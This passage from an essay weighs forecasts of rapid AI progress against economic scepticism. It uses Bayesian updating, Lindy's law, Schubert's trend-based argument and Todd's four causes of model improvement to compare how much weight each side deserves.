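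One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so claims about them need extraordinary evidence. If someone gives the superintelligence perspective a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if that perspective is true as if it is false, the chance rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.99), or about 17%. At 17%, they would still think the enthusiasts are probably wrong, but would be foolish to ignore them.

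In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that cautious people used to be right to dismiss forecasts of human-level AI, because those forecasts rested on speculative comparisons with the brain. He says such forecasts now rest on measured trends in time horizons and revenue. In his view, people who expect very slow progress have to predict that revenue growth will fall sharply, and they bear the burden of proof.

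Schubert and Williams are both being conservative, but Schubert assumes that a trend in AI will continue, while Williams assumes that the world will keep changing at roughly its usual pace, which is a much older trend. By Lindy's law, an AI trend that began in 2019 has a 64% chance of lasting another four years. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870, and that trend has a 97% chance of lasting another four years. If Williams's superintelligence perspective is right, the AI trend would soon break the economic one. Both trends can continue only if better AI takes a long time to affect the economy, as Williams expects.

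Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied to Schubert that extending a trend without explaining what causes it is "mysticism", and that by the same reasoning an accelerating car would eventually pass the speed of light. The objection is sound against anyone who offers only a chart, but it applies less to Todd, whose 2025 article named four causes: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing power when a model answers, and better software for running models as agents. He predicted that all four would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. These causes explain why the models keep improving, but not how quickly a hospital or an insurance company will reorganise itself around them, which the sceptics have so far forecast more accurately.
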